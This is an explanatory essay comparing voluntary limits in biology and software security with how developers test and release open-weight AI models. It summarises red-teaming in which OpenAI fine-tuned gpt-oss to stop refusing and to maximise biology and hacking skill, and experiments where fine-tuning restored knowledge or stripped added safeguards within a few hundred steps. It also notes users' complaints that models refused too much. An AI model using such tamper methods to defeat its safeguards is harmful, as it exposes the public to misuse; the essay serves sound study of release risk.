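In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into bacteria, but postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including several who were doing this kind of work, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments involving genes from animal viruses.

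Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Berg later wrote that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now argued for ending the restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that temporary advice would become law. By several accounts, the lawyers helped persuade the doubters by explaining who would be liable if a technician were infected.

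In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them in 1979 as experiments showed the danger was smaller than people had feared. No known illness resulted from the research. Some biologists concluded that the alarm had been unnecessary, though a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. Others objected that scientists had decided too much among themselves and had left biological weapons off the agenda. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some experiments at Harvard in 1976.

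Berg doubted that the approach would work again. He noted in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked in public institutions and could speak without worrying about commercial interests. That is not true of most people who train large AI models.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work.

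Supporters of the request thought the papers could help someone start a pandemic. Opponents, including many flu researchers, replied that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favored full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its advice in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted in the minority, complained that the board had heard a one-sided case.

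Both papers came out in full that year, and the argument continued. In 2014 scientists formed two rival groups, one calling for limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous and the other defending that research. The US government stopped funding some of this work that October and resumed in December 2017.

The flu researchers accepted a temporary pause, as Berg's colleagues had. They resisted an outside board's proposal to keep finished work permanently secret, which would have left other scientists unable to judge the danger for themselves.

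### OpenAI tries to misuse its own model

In 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models, saying it needed more time for safety tests. Companies had usually tested whether a model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI instead took the role of an attacker. It assumed the attacker was a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

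The team first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained two versions to be as good as possible at one skill each: biology, with access to a web browser, and hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats.

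The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking training made little difference. Neither o3 nor any version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

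The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overestimated the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Other flaws lowered the risk estimate, since the training data were limited and attackers might have found better methods. Wallace and colleagues also warned that risk could accumulate over successive releases.

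Just before the release, Özcan and colleagues had criticized OpenAI's testing as voluntary and lacking outside oversight. OpenAI did bring in outsiders, but only to review its methods, explaining that repeating the training would have taken too many resources. One reviewer, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent ones and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for "High". The company told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not reveal them, so an outsider could learn how OpenAI tested the model but not what result would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its statement before publication, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

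Developers argued mostly about whether the models were any good. VentureBeat reported that early reactions were split almost evenly. Simon Willison was impressed, and Nathan Lambert welcomed OpenAI's return to open releases. A co-founder of Nous Research, which makes competing open models, called the release "a legitimate nothing burger". Some users complained that the models refused too much or knew too little about the world, and a few suspected that OpenAI had restricted the training data for safety reasons. People disliked the limits they ran into while using the models, and hardly any of the reactions concerned the tests. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek had not visibly asked what malicious fine-tuning could do to their models.

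### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI is a research group that has published open language models with their data and code. Its paper *Deep Ignorance* says that most safeguards for open-weight models were designed for closed ones, so fine-tuning removes them easily, even by accident. The group wanted a method that suited what the open community values, so it tried to keep models from learning dangerous information in the first place. A model that never learned something can't reveal it, even if someone removes all its refusals.

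O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the team first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. A program searched for about 6,000 telltale terms, and in some versions a small AI model then checked the documents it had flagged. The strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed.

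The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions on related subjects. The filtered models scored close to chance on these questions and did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models improved but were still behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps. One failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

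O'Brien and colleagues were frank about the limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might.
- The models were small and much weaker than the best ones, and the tests were multiple-choice.
- Ten thousand steps is not many for a determined attacker. The researchers thought that collecting good training material might be the real obstacle, since the set they used had cost its makers over $200,000 along with the test questions.
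- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language.

EleutherAI released 18 models from the project so that anyone could test the claim, and other researchers did. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper called the work a "proof of concept" and said that filtering data accurately at scale was still very hard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could restore excluded abilities in models trained on biological sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, disagrees, arguing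 that much of the resistance in the original experiment may have come from how the team tested the models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with suppressing unwanted knowledge during training. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for the unwanted kind, and an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone, though their model had only about a billion weights.

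This dispute is about whether the method works, and the researchers have tried to settle it with experiments rather than accusations of seeking profit or power. It is harder to tell whether developers have adopted the method. On O'Brien's page on the forum LessWrong, one person who had seen little about filtering from open-model developers asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. OpenAI had filtered some of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount from several biology sources, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Halving the data on a subject may not be enough to make a model ignorant of it.

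### Developers set their own conditions

In 2026 some developers of open-weight models began to publish their conditions for releasing weights. Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of the model by four outside organizations. It also describes a version of OpenAI's method, in which Thinking Machines trained copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk to that of existing open-weight models.

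For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. A few trusted defenders would use the model first, then the public would use it through a monitored service, and the company would release the weights only if the evidence supported it. The company compares the early stage with disclosure in software security, where vendors get time to write a fix. The comparison works for hacking, because defenders can repair flaws during the delay, but it is weaker for biology, where a few months would not give the public a vaccine. The proposal also has no deadline, and Thinking Machines says it has yet to decide what evidence would justify each step or what should halt the process. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, complained that the model card for Inkling, which describes the model at its release, was much shorter than those of other American labs, and found almost nothing of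 interest in the notes on its training data.

The November framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped to write, sorts models into three zones. Developers may release the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions. They should stage or restrict the release of a yellow model, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3 so that security partners could test it. They should suspend the release of a red model. An open-weight model should move into a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't add protections later. Models well below the frontier need only light checks, which spares most small developers the heavier ones.

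The framework also takes into account how well society could withstand an attack, so the same model might be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later. It recommends an overall judgment instead of a fixed test for each factor, which makes it hard for an outsider to check which zone a model belongs in. Nobody enforces the framework, and Özcan and colleagues had pointed out in 2025 that one company can publish a model much like one that another company considers too dangerous to release. If only one developer observes the red zone, it may lose customers without making anyone safer.

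### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who proposed the limit | Who bore the cost | How narrow it was | Could outsiders check the danger? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Researchers, then companies too | Researchers waited and companies had to make repairs | One flaw, for weeks or months | Yes, after publication | Wide acceptance |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists in the field | The same biologists | Two kinds of experiment, until a conference | Partly, through later experiments | Compliance, then looser rules |
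| Bird flu papers | A government advisory board | Two teams and their field | Details of two papers, with no end date | Hardly, because few people could read them | Lasting division |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI | Tests and a delay for two models | Partly, through reviewers bound to secrecy | Little objection to the tests |
| *Deep Ignorance* | An open-model group and a government institute | Developers who filter, and users who want the missing biology | One subject | Yes, with public models | Technical dispute |
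| Release conditions, 2026 | Developers of open-weight models | The same developers | Mostly the most capable models | Partly | Too early to tell |

Communities seem to have accepted limits more readily when the people proposing them also had to give something up. This may be partly because such people are easier to believe, as with the criminal in Walster's experiment. It could also be that people propose limits on themselves only when they can bear the loss.

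The bird flu case shows that a narrow limit isn't enough to win acceptance, since the board wanted to remove only some details from two papers. The lack of an end date probably mattered more. Security researchers knew the date they could publish, and Berg's letter promised a conference. But there are too few cases to separate the effects of these features, which tend to occur together.

The AI cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai all tested their models and then published the weights, so developers who wanted them faced at most a delay. None of these companies has yet withheld a model's weights because tests showed it was too dangerous. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, gave up experiments they wanted to do. Until an open-weight developer withholds a model for this reason, nobody will know whether programmers accept limits on release or only testing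 beforehand.

### Experiments on the message

The histories can't show how much the speaker matters, but experiments on communication give some idea. Most of these experiments were about climate change or medicine, and few involved specialists.

The largest test of consensus statements is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues. They told some of 10,527 people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This made people's estimates of the agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader's estimate was more accurate than those of about 68 percent of people who hadn't seen the message. It changed beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly raise support for action. Adding that 88 percent of climate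 scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. The message worked somewhat better on people who trusted climate scientists less, which counts against the fear that such statements polarize people.

Learning about a consensus can change people's behavior when they have badly misjudged it. Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found that 90 percent of Czech doctors trusted the covid vaccines, while most of the public thought only about half did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted for months.

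In the best test on professionals, Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) worked with England's chief medical officer, a doctor, who wrote to family doctors at practices that prescribed unusually many antibiotics. The letter told them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80 percent of others in the area. Over six months, these practices prescribed 3.3 percent less than similar ones that received no letter. The comparison was about the doctors' own work, and the letter asked for something they already knew was good practice.

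Warnings from members of one's own group also have modest effects. Goldberg and colleagues (2021) spent a month showing Republicans in two congressional districts online videos in which conservatives and evangelical Christians talked about climate change. Acceptance that climate change is real and harmful rose by several percentage points. Larsen and colleagues (2023) placed a YouTube advertisement in which Donald Trump recommended the covid vaccine, and estimated that it led to about 104,000 more vaccinations across 1,014 counties, or roughly 100 per county.

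| Method | Who received it | Effect | Tried on specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of scientific consensus | Public in 27 countries | 0.47 standard deviations on perceived agreement, 0.06 to 0.10 on beliefs | No |
| Doctors' views on vaccines | Czech public | About 4 points more vaccination | No |
| Letter comparing doctors with colleagues | English family doctors | 3.3 percent fewer antibiotics | Yes |
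| Videos by conservatives | Republicans | Several points on beliefs | No |
| Trump's vaccine advertisement | American YouTube users | About 100 vaccinations per county | No |

An honest consensus statement about open weights could cover only what specialists agree on, such as that outsiders can remove safeguards and that nobody can recall a released model. Most programmers in the debate already accept both points, so the statement would correct few mistakes. It couldn't include the claim that a particular model is too dangerous to release, because specialists don't agree on that.

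Opposing specialists have tried to settle disputes by working together, with mixed results. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had published conflicting findings on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2023, with Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together and found that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Both could accept this because they were arguing about the same data. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness also agreed in advance on experiments to test them, but after the first results appeared in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight weeks of discussion about AI catastrophe barely changed the skeptics' views.

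Some questions about open-weight models are closer to the argument about income. Researchers who disagree over whether data filtering lasts can all download the same 18 models. They could agree beforehand on the attacker's budget and the score that would count as failure, then publish the result together, whoever turned out to be right.
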